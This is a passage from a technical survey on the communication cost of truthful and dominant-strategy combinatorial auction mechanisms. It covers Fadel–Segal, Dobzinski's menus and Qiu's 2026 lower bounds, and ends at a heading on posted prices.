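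Auctions do not meet these conditions, because a bidder must value two allocations equally if they give the bidder the same bundle, and extra items never reduce a bundle's value. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) shows how restricting values can allow other truthful rules. In its example, two people choose among a, b and c, and all values lie between 0 and 1. The rule subtracts 1.5 from the total for a and picks the outcome with the highest total, except that it picks c whenever the first person values c at least 0.5 above b and the second values c at least 0.5 below b. If the first person values b at 0.2 and c at 0.8, and the second values b at 0.9 and c at 0.1, the rule picks c although b has the higher total. The rule is truthful with suitable payments, but no choice of weights and bonuses produces it.

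Ron Lavi, Ahuva Mu'alem and Noam Nisan proved in 2003 that deterministic truthful auctions satisfying four natural conditions are affine maximisers. The limits in the table also hold for these auctions, because weights and bonuses neither improve the ratio nor save communication. An affine maximiser's allocation never has higher welfare than the best one in its range. If every bidder i multiplies their values by the same huge number and divides them by their weight c_i, the weights cancel and the bonuses become too small to matter. The affine maximiser then finds the allocation in its range with the highest unweighted welfare, so it needs at least as many bits as the maximal-in-range mechanism with the same range.

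### Are these the best deterministic truthful mechanisms?

Some researchers conjecture that no deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee more than the best maximal-in-range mechanism. Qiu and Weinberg note that, for each class in the table, the best known deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication has always been maximal-in-range.

The conjecture is true if the auctioneer may ask only value queries. No deterministic truthful mechanism that makes polynomially many value queries can achieve a better ratio than m/log m for general valuations, or √(m/log m) for submodular, XOS and subadditive valuations, up to constant factors. But for general, XOS and subadditive valuations, value queries have the same limits even when bidders are honest, so the result does not show whether requiring truthfulness worsens the ratio. The submodular case is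 better evidence that it does, because value queries achieve a constant ratio when bidders are honest.

The conjecture fails for some narrower classes, such as single-minded bidders. For these bidders, the greedy allocation with a different payment rule is truthful and guarantees a ratio of √m. Daniely and colleagues proved, under a complexity assumption, that no fast maximal-in-range mechanism can guarantee them a ratio of m^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0.

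Qiu wrote in October 2026 that nobody had a non-trivial lower bound for general valuations that covered all deterministic truthful mechanisms. If a mechanism must be dominant-strategy truthful, the best possible ratio is m/k. The many-partition mechanism achieves this ratio because all its bidders can report at the same time.

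## What truthfulness adds to the communication cost

The limits in the previous section apply only to maximal-in-range mechanisms and their close relatives. Other truthful mechanisms might still match the best honest protocol with the same number of bits. They could also fall behind because, unlike an honest protocol, they must calculate payments and can use only allocation rules that some payments make truthful.

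### Payments the protocol does not reveal

In one protocol for selling a single item, bidder 1 announces a value and bidder 2 then names the winner. This does not reveal bidder 1's VCG payment, and Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, showed that no other payments make the protocol truthful either. In their example, bidder 1 values the item at 1, 2, 3 or 4 and bidder 2 values it at any number from 0 to 5, so the protocol takes three bits.

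If bidder 2's value is 0.5, bidder 1 wins with any announcement. The price must be the same after every announcement, or bidder 1 would always make the one with the lowest price. The auctioneer learns nothing else that could change the price, so bidder 1 must always pay the same amount p more for winning than for losing. If p is at most 2.5, bidder 1 with value 3 gains by announcing 4 when bidder 2's value is 3.5. If p is above 2.5, bidder 1 with value 2 gains by announcing 1 and losing when bidder 2's value is 1.5.

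Fadel and Segal found that no three-bit protocol for this auction can be made truthful, but five bits are enough. Bidder 1 sends a value in two bits, and bidder 2 simultaneously uses three bits to say which of bidder 1's possible values they would outbid.

The same method works for every protocol. Each bidder reports, all at once, what they would send at every point of the protocol tree where it might be their turn. The auctioneer uses the reports to run the protocol, and charges each bidder what someone with a valuation matching their report would pay in a truthful mechanism that collects full valuations. A tree for a protocol of b bits has at most 2^b − 1 such points, so the reports take at most 2^b − 1 bits. So if some payments make a rule truthful, truthfulness raises its communication at most exponentially. Fadel and Segal did not know whether the increase could ever be that large.

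Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2008), in *Informational Overhead of Incentive Compatibility*, found a rule for which the communication added by truthfulness grows with the number of people. In it, n people sit in a circle, and each has a private value between 0 and 1, written with k bits, for a prize that several people can win at once. If all values are at least 1/2, everyone wins. If exactly one person's value is below 1/2, that person alone wins, provided the value is no more than 1/2 below the next person's. Otherwise nobody wins.

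To find the winners among n people with k-bit values, everyone sends one bit saying whether their value is at least 1/2. If one person is below 1/2, the next person announces their full value and the person below 1/2 replies with one bit. This takes at most n + k + 1 bits. If losers pay nothing, each winner must pay the lowest value that would still have won. When everyone wins, each person pays the next person's value minus 1/2, so the payments reveal all the values and take n(k − 1) bits. With ten people and 100-bit values, finding the winners takes at most 111 bits and the payments take 990.

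Truthfulness adds less communication in ordinary problems. In a single-item auction, the bidders can find the winner, run the protocol again without the winner to find the second-highest bidder, and have that bidder announce their value. Babaioff and colleagues show that this at most triples the communication.

### A price with exponentially many digits

Dobzinski and Ron (2021), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, settled Fadel and Segal's question with a rule whose payments take exponentially more communication to compute than its outcome. The outcomes are levels of a service. Ann's value for a level is her private number r times a weight that everyone knows. Ben doesn't care which level she gets, but his private information determines how large r must be for her to get each level.

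A small version has three levels with weights 1, 101 and 10,101. Suppose Ben's thresholds are 3, 7 and 9.

| Level | Value to Ann | Lowest r that gets it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 101r | 7 | 703 |
| 3 | 10,101r | 9 | 90,703 |

At each threshold, the price of the next level must rise by exactly as much as its value to Ann. At r = 7, for example, level 2 is worth 700 more to her than level 1, so it must cost 700 more. The price of level 3 therefore contains all of Ben's thresholds as the digits 9, 07 and 03.

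Ann and Ben can find the level with two short messages: Ann sends r, and Ben names the level. With 2^k levels, each message takes k + 1 bits, but the price of the top level depends on Ben's 2^k thresholds. There are doubly exponentially many possible lists of thresholds, and each leads to a different price, so stating the price takes exponentially many bits. Dobzinski and Ron prove that every truthful mechanism for this rule needs exponentially many bits.

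Computing a payment can be hard even when there are few possible payments, as in Dobzinski and Ron's second example. Ben and Charlie each hold a string of bits. The outcome depends on whether both have a 1 in one particular position, but Ann's payment depends on whether there is any position where both have a 1, so computing it is as hard as the disjointness problem.

Welfare maximisation mostly avoids this extra communication. Once the bidders have found the best allocation, each can report their value for their own bundle, and the auctioneer can then compute Groves payments with a free term of zero. For n bidders with k-bit values, this adds only nk bits, or 300 bits for ten bidders with 30-bit values. But it is very expensive for the seller, who must pay each bidder the sum of the others' values. Charging VCG payments instead takes at most n further optimisations, each leaving out one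 bidder.

Dobzinski and Ron found an auction of identical units in which finding the best allocation takes k bits of communication, but computing truthful payments takes exponentially many. The auction exceeds the bound of nk extra bits only because a single value in it can take exponentially many bits to write. If values have an ordinary length, the payments are not the reason VCG needs so much communication.

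### Random payments

The auctioneer can avoid an exponentially long payment by drawing it at random, if bidders care only about what they pay on average. In the small example, suppose Ann's number r is 10. She gets level 3, which is worth 101,010 to her. By the scaling argument for VCG payments, her utility grows with r at a rate equal to the weight of the level she would get at that r. Her utility is therefore 4 × 1 + 2 × 101 + 1 × 10,101 = 10,307, so she pays 101,010 − 10,307 = 90,703.

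To calculate this sum exactly, the auctioneer must know all of Ben's thresholds. To estimate it, the auctioneer draws a random number z between 0 and 10, asks Ben which level Ann would have got with z, and charges her 101,010 minus ten times the weight of that level.

| Random number z | Probability | Level with z | Ann pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 30% | None | 101,010 |
| 3 to 7 | 40% | 1 | 101,000 |
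| 7 to 9 | 20% | 2 | 100,000 |
| 9 to 10 | 10% | 3 | 0 |

The average is exactly 90,703, and finding the payment takes one more run of the protocol. Dobzinski and Ron extend this to bidders whose possible valuations form a convex set, by scaling the whole valuation with a random factor. General, subadditive, XOS and submodular valuations all form convex sets. The total communication is then polynomial in n and the communication needed to find the outcome. However, Ann either pays almost everything the service is worth to her or gets it for nothing, so honesty is optimal only if she does not mind the risk.

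Without random payments, an exponential increase in communication is still possible, but only if there are very many possible outcomes. Dobzinski and Ron show that if each person either wins or loses, as in the circle, a rule that takes C bits needs at most about nC² bits with payments. Payments can add a lot of communication in special cases, but they do not explain why the known truthful mechanisms for auctions do so much worse than protocols that assume honesty.

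### Every truthful mechanism is a set of menus

The second possible reason is that truthfulness restricts the choice of allocations. Suppose the other bidders' valuations are fixed and bidder 1 could win the same bundle with two different reports, at different prices. Bidder 1 would always make the cheaper report, so a truthful mechanism must charge the same price for both. Each bundle therefore has one price for bidder 1, which depends only on the other bidders' valuations. This is the taxation principle. These prices form bidder 1's menu, with an infinite price for any bundle that bidder 1 cannot win. The mechanism must give bidder 1 a bundle with the highest utility at these prices.

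The payments bidder 2 faced for each bundle in the three-bidder VCG example were such a menu. Under VCG with two bidders, bidder 1's menu is the dual of bidder 2's valuation, so different valuations for bidder 2 produce different menus for bidder 1.

Dobzinski defines the taxation complexity of a mechanism as the base-2 logarithm of the largest number of different menus that any one bidder might face. It doesn't measure how long or complicated a menu is. A second-price auction with two bidders and values of 0, 1, 2 or 3 has four menus, one for each price, so its taxation complexity is 2 bits. In VCG with two bidders, four items and values of 0 or 1, each of the other bidder's 167 possible valuations produces a different menu, so the taxation complexity is about 7.4 bits.

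Dobzinski proved that a truthful mechanism for general valuations must communicate at least as many bits as its taxation complexity. A slightly weaker bound, one bit lower, has a short proof if all prices are finite:

1. At the end of the mechanism, let bidder 1 send one more bit, which is 1 if their utility is positive and 0 if it isn't.
2. For each menu P that bidder 1 might face, choose valuations of the other bidders that produce it, and give bidder 1 a valuation equal to P itself. Every bundle is then worth exactly its price, so the last bit is 0.
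3. Suppose two menus P and Q led to the same transcript. By the crossing property, bidder 1 would also produce this transcript with valuation P when facing Q, and with valuation Q when facing P.
4. The menus differ, so some bundle is cheaper on one of them. In one of the mixed cases, bidder 1 can buy that bundle for less than it is worth and must have positive utility. The last bit is then 1, which contradicts step 3.

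Each menu therefore needs its own transcript. Applied to VCG, this is the matched-pair argument again, but it uses only truthfulness, so it also covers truthful mechanisms that don't always find the best allocation. The bound extends to subadditive bidders, because adding the same large amount to the value of every non-empty bundle makes any menu a subadditive valuation. For XOS bidders, the taxation complexity is at most m(C + 1) if the mechanism uses C bits. For submodular bidders, Dobzinski's bound also depends on the number of different prices on the menus, and he left open whether this dependence can be removed.

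The argument fails for gross substitutes bidders. Each further item costs such a bidder more as their rival runs out of close alternatives, so a valuation that copied the menu would have complements and fall outside the class. VCG for these bidders uses polynomial communication even though its taxation complexity is exponential. The same protocol would no longer be truthful if bidders could have richer valuations, because they would have new ways to deviate.

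Conversely, a mechanism with few menus usually needs little communication. With two bidders, each can send the index of the menu that their valuation presents to the other, then name a favourite bundle with m bits. The exceptions involve ties. Dobzinski constructed a mechanism with only two menus that still takes exponentially many bits, because the choice among equally good bundles depends on both valuations in a complicated way. With more than two bidders, all but one must work out together which menu they present to the remaining bidder. Dobzinski showed that this takes communication polynomial in the taxation complexity, the communication needed to find the price of one bundle, and the numbers of items and bidders.

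### From truthful mechanisms to one-round protocols

Menus also limit what two bidders can gain by communicating over several rounds. Suppose a truthful mechanism always sells every item and there are no ties. Let each bidder send one message, the index of the menu they present to the other. Bidder 1's bundle depends only on bidder 1's valuation and bidder 2's message. Because every item is sold, bidder 1 also gets exactly the items bidder 2 does not, and those depend only on bidder 2's valuation and bidder 1's message. Bidder 1's bundle therefore stays the same if either valuation changes without changing that bidder's message, so the two messages alone determine the allocation.

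Dobzinski's theorem says that if a truthful mechanism for two general, subadditive or XOS bidders guarantees some share of the maximum welfare, then a one-round protocol has the same guarantee and its communication is at most polynomially larger. This does not hold for protocols that assume honest bidders, because answers in later rounds can save exponentially many bits. Proving that one-round protocols do badly therefore proves that truthful mechanisms do badly too, even those with many rounds.

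### The first separation

Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* to find the first gap in communication between truthful mechanisms and honest protocols. For two XOS bidders, a short honest protocol guarantees 3/4 of the maximum welfare. A deterministic truthful mechanism needs exponential communication to guarantee any fixed share above 3/4 − 1/240, or about 74.6%.

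The proof starts from an earlier construction, which is easiest to follow with 36 items. Ann and Ben each have a guide set of 18 items, and the two guide sets share 12. Each bidder also has an exponentially long list of random sets of 18 items, 12 of them from the bidder's own guide set. A bidder values a bundle at the largest number of items it shares with any one set on their list. Because the guide sets overlap heavily, a random set from Ann's list and one from Ben's together cover only about 27 items. But each list may also contain a special set, and the two special sets together cover all 36.

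Ann cannot recognise her special set, because it contains 12 items from her guide set, as each of her other sets does. If Ben told her his guide set, she could pick out the special set, because it has only 6 items in common with his guide set and her other sets have about 10. In a single round, she would have to describe her whole list.

So one round is not enough to find out how much welfare is possible, but a good allocation is still easy to find. The auctioneer can give Ann the 18 items of any ordinary set on her list and Ben the rest. If Ben has a special set, he gets about 10 of its items, so total welfare is about 28 out of 36, or 78%. If there are no special sets, this allocation is nearly optimal.

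Assadi and colleagues closed this loophole by giving each bidder two guide sets and lists with sets of both kinds. The special sets all belong to one kind, chosen at random. The guide sets are arranged so that any ordinary set of Ann's and any ordinary set of Ben's, whether or not they are of the same kind, together cover less than three quarters of the items. One can then tell from any allocation that beats the 74.6% limit which kind the special sets are, and learning this in one round takes exponentially many bits.

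The gap is less than half a percentage point, and the theorem shows it only for enormous auctions. Ruling out a one-round guarantee halfway between 74.6% and 75% requires more than 2 × 10^15 items. The result matters because nobody had previously proved any gap between the approximation guarantees of the two kinds of protocol in a combinatorial auction.

The result doesn't extend to three XOS bidders. Protocols that assume honest bidders then guarantee only 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of the optimal welfare, so a limit of 74.6% on truthful mechanisms doesn't show that truthfulness lowers the achievable share. A better two-bidder proof of the same kind couldn't bring the limit below 70%, because a one-round protocol for two XOS bidders already guarantees 23/32, or about 72%.

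### Three bidders

*Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) analyses menus directly for three bidders, each of whom may be subadditive or single-minded. A protocol that assumes honest bidders can guarantee half the maximum welfare with polynomial communication, but any deterministic truthful mechanism needs exponential communication to guarantee more than (√3 − 1)/2, or about 36.6%.

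Suppose one bidder wants only the bundle S, and the other two are subadditive and could reach a welfare of 100 between them. The single-minded bidder's menu contains a price p for S, which cannot depend on how much that bidder values it. Two things can go wrong:

- The bidder values S at slightly more than p and buys it, but the items that are left are worth almost nothing to the others. Welfare is about p, when it could have been 100.
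- The bidder values S at slightly less than p and does not buy it, although the others could have reached 100 without S. A short protocol can guarantee only half of what two subadditive bidders could achieve, so welfare may be 50, when it could have been 100 + p.

Raising the price improves the first case but worsens the second. The two losses balance at p ≈ 36.6, where the mechanism gets 36.6 out of 100 in the first case and 50 out of 136.6 in the second.

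If bidders are honest, a protocol can avoid the problem by asking the single-minded bidder to name S, and the others can then easily work out whether the remaining items are worth anything to them. A truthful mechanism must have a suitable price ready for every possible S. Ron and colleagues prove that the bidders need exponential communication to determine a menu good enough to beat 36.6% of the optimal welfare, and Dobzinski's results imply that the mechanism then needs exponential communication too.

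They also proved a limit of (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%, for two bidders who may each be XOS or single-minded. The same two losses balance at this value if a single XOS bidder replaces the two subadditive ones, which makes the second case yield 100 instead of 50. Short protocols guarantee 75% in this setting if the bidders are honest.

The table compares these limits with the share of 1/n that the truthful one-bundle auction guarantees.

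| Bidders | Short honest protocol | Limit for short deterministic truthful mechanisms | One-bundle auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, XOS | 75% | 74.6% | 50% |
| Two, each XOS or single-minded | 75% | 61.8% | 50% |
| Three, each subadditive or single-minded | 50% | 36.6% | 33.3% |

In the last case, the simplest truthful auction is within about three percentage points of the limit. For two XOS bidders, a much better truthful mechanism may exist.

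### How far the proofs are from the known mechanisms

The three-bidder separation still holds when the number of bidders grows in proportion to log m, because an honest protocol can try every set of single-minded winners. It doesn't hold for much larger numbers, because the honest ratio of 3 that Qiu and colleagues found for many such bidders is only 33.3% of the optimal welfare, which is below 36.6%.

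With many XOS bidders, short protocols that assume honest bidders guarantee 63% of the optimal welfare however many items are sold, but the share that the best known deterministic truthful mechanisms guarantee shrinks towards zero as the number of items m grows. Their approximation ratio is √(m/log m), so with a million items they guarantee about half a percent, ignoring constant factors.

Qiu wrote in October 2026 that lower bounds separating deterministic truthful mechanisms from honest protocols exist only in restricted settings, where the gaps are constant factors. When there are many submodular, XOS or subadditive bidders, nobody has ruled out a short deterministic truthful mechanism that does as well as the best honest protocol.

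## Dominant strategies and the weaker notion of truthfulness

The proven welfare losses are far larger when honesty must be a dominant strategy, the best choice for each bidder whatever the others do. For gross substitutes bidders, VCG finds the best allocation with polynomial communication and is truthful in the weaker sense. Under two mild conditions on payments, no deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee these bidders any fixed share of the maximum welfare.

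### A reply that punishes honesty

Suppose Ann and Ben compete for one item in a second-price auction, and each values it at a whole number from 0 to 3. Ann announces her value, and Ben hears it before he announces his. Ann's value is 2. Ben has decided to reply "3" if Ann announces 2, and "0" if she announces anything else.

| Ann announces | Ben replies | Result for Ann | Ann's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
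| 2 (honest) | 3 | Loses | 0 |
| 3 (a lie) | 0 | Wins and pays 0 | 2 |

An honest Ben would give the same reply to both announcements, and Ann does best by announcing 2 against any fixed reply. The auction is therefore truthful, but honesty is not a dominant strategy. Ben's plan may also hurt him, because he pays 2 for the item if it is worth nothing to him and Ann is honest.

Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, call such a plan "crazy" and identify two conditions it requires. Ben must learn something about Ann's valuation before he replies, and he must have both a reply that is good for her and one that is bad for her.

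Interactive versions of VCG usually let bidders see each other's answers and respond to them. To find the best allocation for gross substitutes bidders, the auctioneer quotes prices over many rounds, and everyone sees the answers. To find Ann's payment, the auctioneer reruns the optimisation without her. In the rerun, the other bidders can base their answers on what she said in the main run, and so raise or lower her payment. The truthfulness proof for VCG excludes this by holding the others' reports fixed.

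Some interactive auctions do have dominant strategies. If the price of a single item rises continuously until only one bidder remains, each bidder should stay until the price reaches their value, whatever the others do. A bidder gains nothing by leaving earlier and risks paying more than their value by staying longer.

### Reporting everything at once

The two notions of truthfulness coincide when all bidders report their full valuations at the same moment. No report can then depend on another, and any report Ben makes would be honest for some valuation. So if honesty is best for Ann whenever her rivals are honest, it is best for her whatever they report.

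This requires each bidder to report 2^m − 1 numbers. Fadel and Segal's one-round method also removes the danger, so dominant strategies require at most exponentially more communication than truthfulness in the weaker sense.

Dominant strategies often require no extra communication. Dobzinski and colleagues point out that in almost all known deterministic mechanisms for rich valuations, the bidders begin by sending, in the first round, their values for every bundle they could win. For two bidders whose valuation class includes all XOS valuations, any truthful mechanism has a dominant-strategy version that uses only polynomially more communication. For three bidders with general valuations, however, they constructed an allocation rule that a truthful mechanism can carry out with c bits, while every dominant-strategy mechanism for it needs a number of bits exponential in c.

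### The first exponential gap

Rubinstein and colleagues had already found such a gap with two bidders, using a narrow class of valuations. In the simplest version of their auction, Ann and Ben each receive half of m items. Ann values one half at 4, the other half at 1, and every other set of m/2 items at 0. For every way of splitting the items into two halves, Ben values one half at 5 and the other at 0. The best allocation uses Ann's split and gives Ben the half he prefers.

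Ann could name her favourite half and let Ben choose between that half and the rest. If Ben always took the half she named, she would do better to name the other one. Ann is safer naming the split without revealing which half she prefers. She then gains nothing by naming a wrong split, whatever Ben does, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

This repair fails when two such auctions take place together, each with its own m items. Suppose Ben uses the following plan:

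| Ann names | Ben leaves her | Ann's value |
|---|---|---|
| Her true split in both auctions | The half she likes less, twice | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Her true split in the first auction and a wrong one in the second | Her favourite half in the first, a worthless half in the second | 4 + 0 = 4 |

Running the auctions one after the other does not help, because Ben can base his choice in the second on what Ann revealed in the first. If Ben reported his preferences for all splits in advance, he could not punish her, but he would have to cover exponentially many splits.

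Rubinstein and colleagues proved that every dominant-strategy mechanism for this double auction needs a number of bits proportional to the number of splits. If each auction has forty items, it has about 69 billion splits. A dominant-strategy mechanism then needs more than three billion bits, while a truthful mechanism needs 76 bits: 37 for each split that Ann names and one for each of Ben's choices.

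To rule out the possibility that payments could make a short mechanism work, Rubinstein and colleagues allow Ann to have valuations under which every bundle is worth nothing. With such a valuation, she would steer towards whichever outcome paid her most or cost her least, so her payment cannot depend on anything that happens after she starts to speak.

### Exponential gaps in ordinary auctions

Dobzinski and colleagues proved that exact welfare maximisation has the same problem in two standard settings: identical items with decreasing marginal values, and different items with gross substitutes valuations.

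Suppose four identical units are for sale. Ann's values for successive units are either 10, 9, 3 and 2 or 10, 9, 4 and 3. Ben's are either 10, 9, 1 and 0 or 10, 8, 1 and 0. In all four combinations, welfare is highest when each bidder gets two units. Under VCG, Ben pays what his two units would have added to Ann's value, which is 3 + 2 = 5 or 4 + 3 = 7.

Suppose both bidders speak in the first round, and Ben sends different messages for his two valuations while Ann sends the same message for both of hers. Ann can then choose which valuation to act on after seeing Ben's message. If his message is honest, she follows the valuation that makes him pay 7, and otherwise the one that makes him pay 5. Ben gets two units either way, so he saves 2 by lying.

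To prevent this, Ann's first message must reveal how much her last two units are worth. The same argument for other numbers of units shows that her first message must determine her whole valuation. A similar argument with the roles reversed shows why Ben's first message must distinguish between his valuations.

For m identical units, dominant strategies require a number of bits proportional to m log m, whereas truthful VCG needs only a number polynomial in log m. For two bidders with gross substitutes valuations, dominant strategies require a number of bits exponential in m.

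Approximation removes the obstacle for identical units. Dobzinski and colleagues give a dominant-strategy mechanism that achieves an approximation ratio of 1 + ε using a number of value queries polynomial in n, log m and 1/ε. They left open whether a similar result is possible for gross substitutes bidders.

For general valuations, they proved that a deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism with an approximation ratio better than m^(1−ε), for any fixed ε > 0, needs exponential communication. Protocols that assume honest bidders achieve a ratio of order √m with polynomial communication. The proof shows that any low-communication mechanism with a ratio better than m^(1−ε) could be turned into a short one-round protocol for honest bidders, and then that no short one-round protocol achieves such a ratio.

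This conversion takes work because dominant-strategy mechanisms need not finish in one round. In one of their examples, Ann can win items only from one half of the set and Ben only from the other. Ann's value for a certain item in Ben's half determines which two items he may choose between, and Ben's value for a certain item in her half does the same for her. Both announce these values at once, and each then picks the better of their two items. Neither can punish the other, since a bidder's second message affects only what that bidder gets. The mechanism uses on the order of log m bits, while any one-round mechanism for the same rule needs on the order of m log m.

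### Limits for many bidders

In October 2026, Qiu settled the question for general valuations and answered the one Dobzinski and colleagues had left open for gross substitutes. Qiu's bounds apply to deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms that use at most 2^k bits, where k is between log m and m. They require that honest bidders never lose money when the others are honest too, and that the auctioneer never pays a bidder.

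The table gives ratios up to constant factors.

| Valuations | Lower limit with dominant strategies and 2^k bits | Known dominant-strategy mechanism, polynomial communication | Known truthful mechanism, polynomial communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | m/k | m/log m | m/log m |
| XOS | (m/k)^(1/5) | √m | √(m/log m) |
| Gross substitutes | (m/k)^(1/7) | √m | 1 (VCG) |

The limit for general valuations is exact, because the many-partition mechanism of Qiu and Weinberg reaches it. The XOS limit also applies to subadditive bidders, and the gross substitutes limit also applies to submodular bidders, because the second class in each pair contains the first. In both cases the limit is well below what known mechanisms achieve.

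The limits describe how the approximation ratio grows in very large auctions. For gross substitutes, the proof rules out a ratio of (m/k)^(1/7)/800, which exceeds 1 only if m/k is above 800^7, or about 2 × 10^20. The result still shows that no constant ratio is possible for all m.

### An auction that one round cannot solve

Qiu starts from an auction in which honest bidders do badly if they have only one round. The bidders are in groups of g. Each group has its own private set of items, and all groups share a pool of at most m/g items. The private sets together contain half of all the items.

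Every bidder has an exponentially long list of candidate sets, whose items come from their group's private set and the pool. For each candidate set, exactly one randomly chosen member of the group values it highly. The private set is one of the candidates, so one member of each group should receive it. The bidders cannot tell which candidate is the private set, because they cannot distinguish private items from pool items.

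Giving each private set to the right bidder produces welfare of at least m/2. Very little welfare can be obtained any other way, because the other candidates need items from the small pool and the other members of the group get little from the private set.

This would be easy with two rounds, because the auctioneer knows the private sets and could announce them, and each bidder could then reply with one bit. In a single round, each bidder would have to describe the whole list. If the messages are much shorter than the list, the auctioneer picks the right member with probability at most 2/g, barely better than guessing. Expected welfare is then below 19m/g, so the ratio is of order g.

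The largest possible g depends on the valuations. A general valuation can make a candidate set worthless if a single item is missing, which allows groups of size proportional to m/k. An XOS bidder gets partial value from part of a set, so the candidate sets must hardly overlap, which requires a larger pool and hence smaller groups. Gross substitutes restricts the values of overlapping sets further, so the groups must be smaller still.

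### Why dominant strategies waste the later rounds

A dominant-strategy mechanism may use many rounds, but Qiu shows that its first informative messages already contain enough information to allocate the private sets well. The proof adds a prize, which is an extra item for XOS and gross substitutes bidders and the full set of items for general bidders.

1. Some bidder, say Ann, is the first to send different messages for two of her possible valuations. Valuations come in so many sizes that a short mechanism must reach this point while the bidders could still have a wide range of valuations.
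2. Suppose Ben's message at this point were the same whether the prize was worth little or a great deal to him. He could wait for Ann's message and then compete for the prize after one of her messages but not after the other. With some valuation, Ann would gain by sending the wrong message. Ben's message must therefore change at some point as his value for the prize rises, and so must that of every bidder except Ann.
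3. Consider a bidder whose value for the prize is just below the point of change. A tiny increase would alter the message but hardly affect the utility of any outcome. The others could treat this bidder normally after the altered message and as badly as possible after the honest one. Honesty is then still best only if the honest message guarantees almost the normal utility, whatever the others do later.
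4. The auctioneer can therefore collect only these messages and work out what each one guarantees. Each private set goes to a random member of its group, with a probability proportional to the value that member's message guarantees.

The normal utility in step 3 could be close to zero, since an honest bidder may pay almost the full value of a bundle. Dobzinski and colleagues could ignore this because their bidders got either the full value of a set or nothing, so even a tiny guaranteed utility showed that a bidder would get a whole set. XOS and gross substitutes bidders, however, may get a small part of a set.

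Qiu's remedy doubles every bidder's value for a few randomly chosen sets on their list. The list is so long that a short message can't reveal which sets these are. The right bidder for a private set therefore usually sends a message that would also fit a doubled value for that set. Suppose the set is worth 50 without doubling. An honest bidder with this value pays at most 50 for it, because honest bidders never make a loss. A bidder who values it at 100 could imitate this bidder and gain at least 50, so they must also gain at least about 50 by being honest. By step 3, the message guarantees nearly this much.

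This procedure would turn a mechanism with a ratio of g/800 into a one-round protocol with a ratio of g/40 and the same amount of communication, but no short one-round protocol can achieve that ratio.

The method reduces mechanisms to one-round protocols, so it cannot prove a limit above about m^(1/3), a ratio that short one-round protocols for honest subadditive bidders can reach. Qiu notes that if the true answer for dominant strategies is closer to √m, as it is for maximal-in-range mechanisms, proving it will need new techniques.

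### Two bidders

With two bidders, selling all the items as one bundle guarantees a ratio of 2 in dominant strategies. Qiu shows that the ratio cannot come arbitrarily close to 1, even for a small subclass of gross substitutes called weighted matroid-rank valuations. Such a valuation gives each item a weight and specifies which sets of items are usable together, and a bundle is worth the total weight of its heaviest usable subset. Every subset of a usable set must be usable, and if one usable set is larger than another, the smaller one must remain usable after adding some item from the larger. For example, a bidder who can use any two items but no more values a bundle at the sum of its two largest weights.

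Any mechanism with a ratio of 1.0001 for two such bidders needs exponential communication. This holds even if the auctioneer picks the mechanism at random from a collection of deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms, as long as honest bidders never end up worse off and no bidder is paid.

The hard case encodes a long string of bits in Ann's valuation. Each position corresponds to a different way of dividing the items into two large blocks and two small ones, and Ben's valuation singles out one position. Ann should get one large block and Ben the other, and the bit at that position determines which small block is also useful to Ann. She can answer with one bit if Ben first names the position, but otherwise she must send the whole string. Even honest bidders therefore need exponential communication to guarantee more than 15/16 of the maximum welfare in one round. Two extra items serve as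 the prize and force Ben to commit himself in the first round, so Ann's first message alone must reveal most of the bits.

### A mechanism with ratio 1.618

For two submodular bidders, Qiu also found a randomised dominant-strategy mechanism that guarantees a share of (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%, which is a ratio of 1.618. It works as follows:

1. Each item goes free to bidder 1 with probability 38.2%, free to bidder 2 with probability 38.2%, and into an auction with probability 23.6%.
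2. Both bidders report at the same time how much each auctioned item would add to the value of their free items.
3. For each auctioned item, the bidder with the higher report may buy it at the other's report.
4. Each bidder buys whichever of the items on offer to them they like best at these prices.

The bidders send at most 2m numbers and name two bundles. Honesty is a dominant strategy because a bidder's report affects only which items they may buy, not the prices. If an item adds less value to the free items than its price, it also adds less than its price to any larger bundle, so the right to buy it is worthless. A bidder who reports honestly gets every right worth having. The other bidder's purchases in the last step come from separate items, so they cannot be used as punishment.

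This reasoning fails for subadditive bidders. The bidder in the first section valued any one of three items at 2, any two at 3 and all three at 5. After receiving one item free, this bidder would gain 1 from either remaining item alone but 3 from both, and would honestly report 1 for each. If the rival reported 1.20 for each, the bidder would miss the chance to buy both for 2.40.

Each half of the mechanism makes up for a weakness of the other. Suppose there are ten items, bidder 1 values any non-empty bundle at 1.01, and bidder 2 values every item at 1. The maximum welfare is 1.01 + 9 = 10.01. If all the items were auctioned, bidder 1 would win the right to buy all ten and buy only one, for a welfare of 1.01. Giving each item to a random bidder produces an average welfare of about 6.0. Under Qiu's mechanism, bidder 1 almost certainly gets a free item and reports 0 for the rest, so bidder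 2 can buy all the auctioned items for nothing. Average welfare is then about 7.2.

Random allocation does worst when bidders are additive and want different items, because it gives each item to the right bidder only half the time. In this case the auction always gives each item to the right bidder, so an item goes to the right bidder with probability 38.2% + 23.6% = 61.8%.

Qiu credits GPT 5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, with proposing the auction for weighted matroid-rank bidders and generating most of the two-bidder lower bound. Qiu then extended the ideas in that bound to many bidders.

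This was the first mechanism with polynomial communication to beat a ratio of 2 for two submodular bidders, even counting mechanisms that are truthful only in the weaker sense. It is randomised, and no known deterministic truthful mechanism beats 2 for these bidders with polynomial communication. For two XOS bidders, no known truthful mechanism does so, even with randomisation.

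## Randomised truthful mechanisms

Qiu's mechanism for two submodular bidders combines random choices with prices that do not depend on a bidder's own report. With many bidders, mechanisms that do the same guarantee far more welfare than any known deterministic truthful mechanism, and they do not have to find the best allocation.

A randomised mechanism is universally truthful if it chooses at random among truthful deterministic mechanisms. Honesty is then optimal even for a bidder who knows how the random choice will turn out. A weaker notion, truthfulness in expectation, requires only that honesty maximises a bidder's average utility, as with Ann's random payments. The mechanisms below are universally truthful.

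### Posted prices

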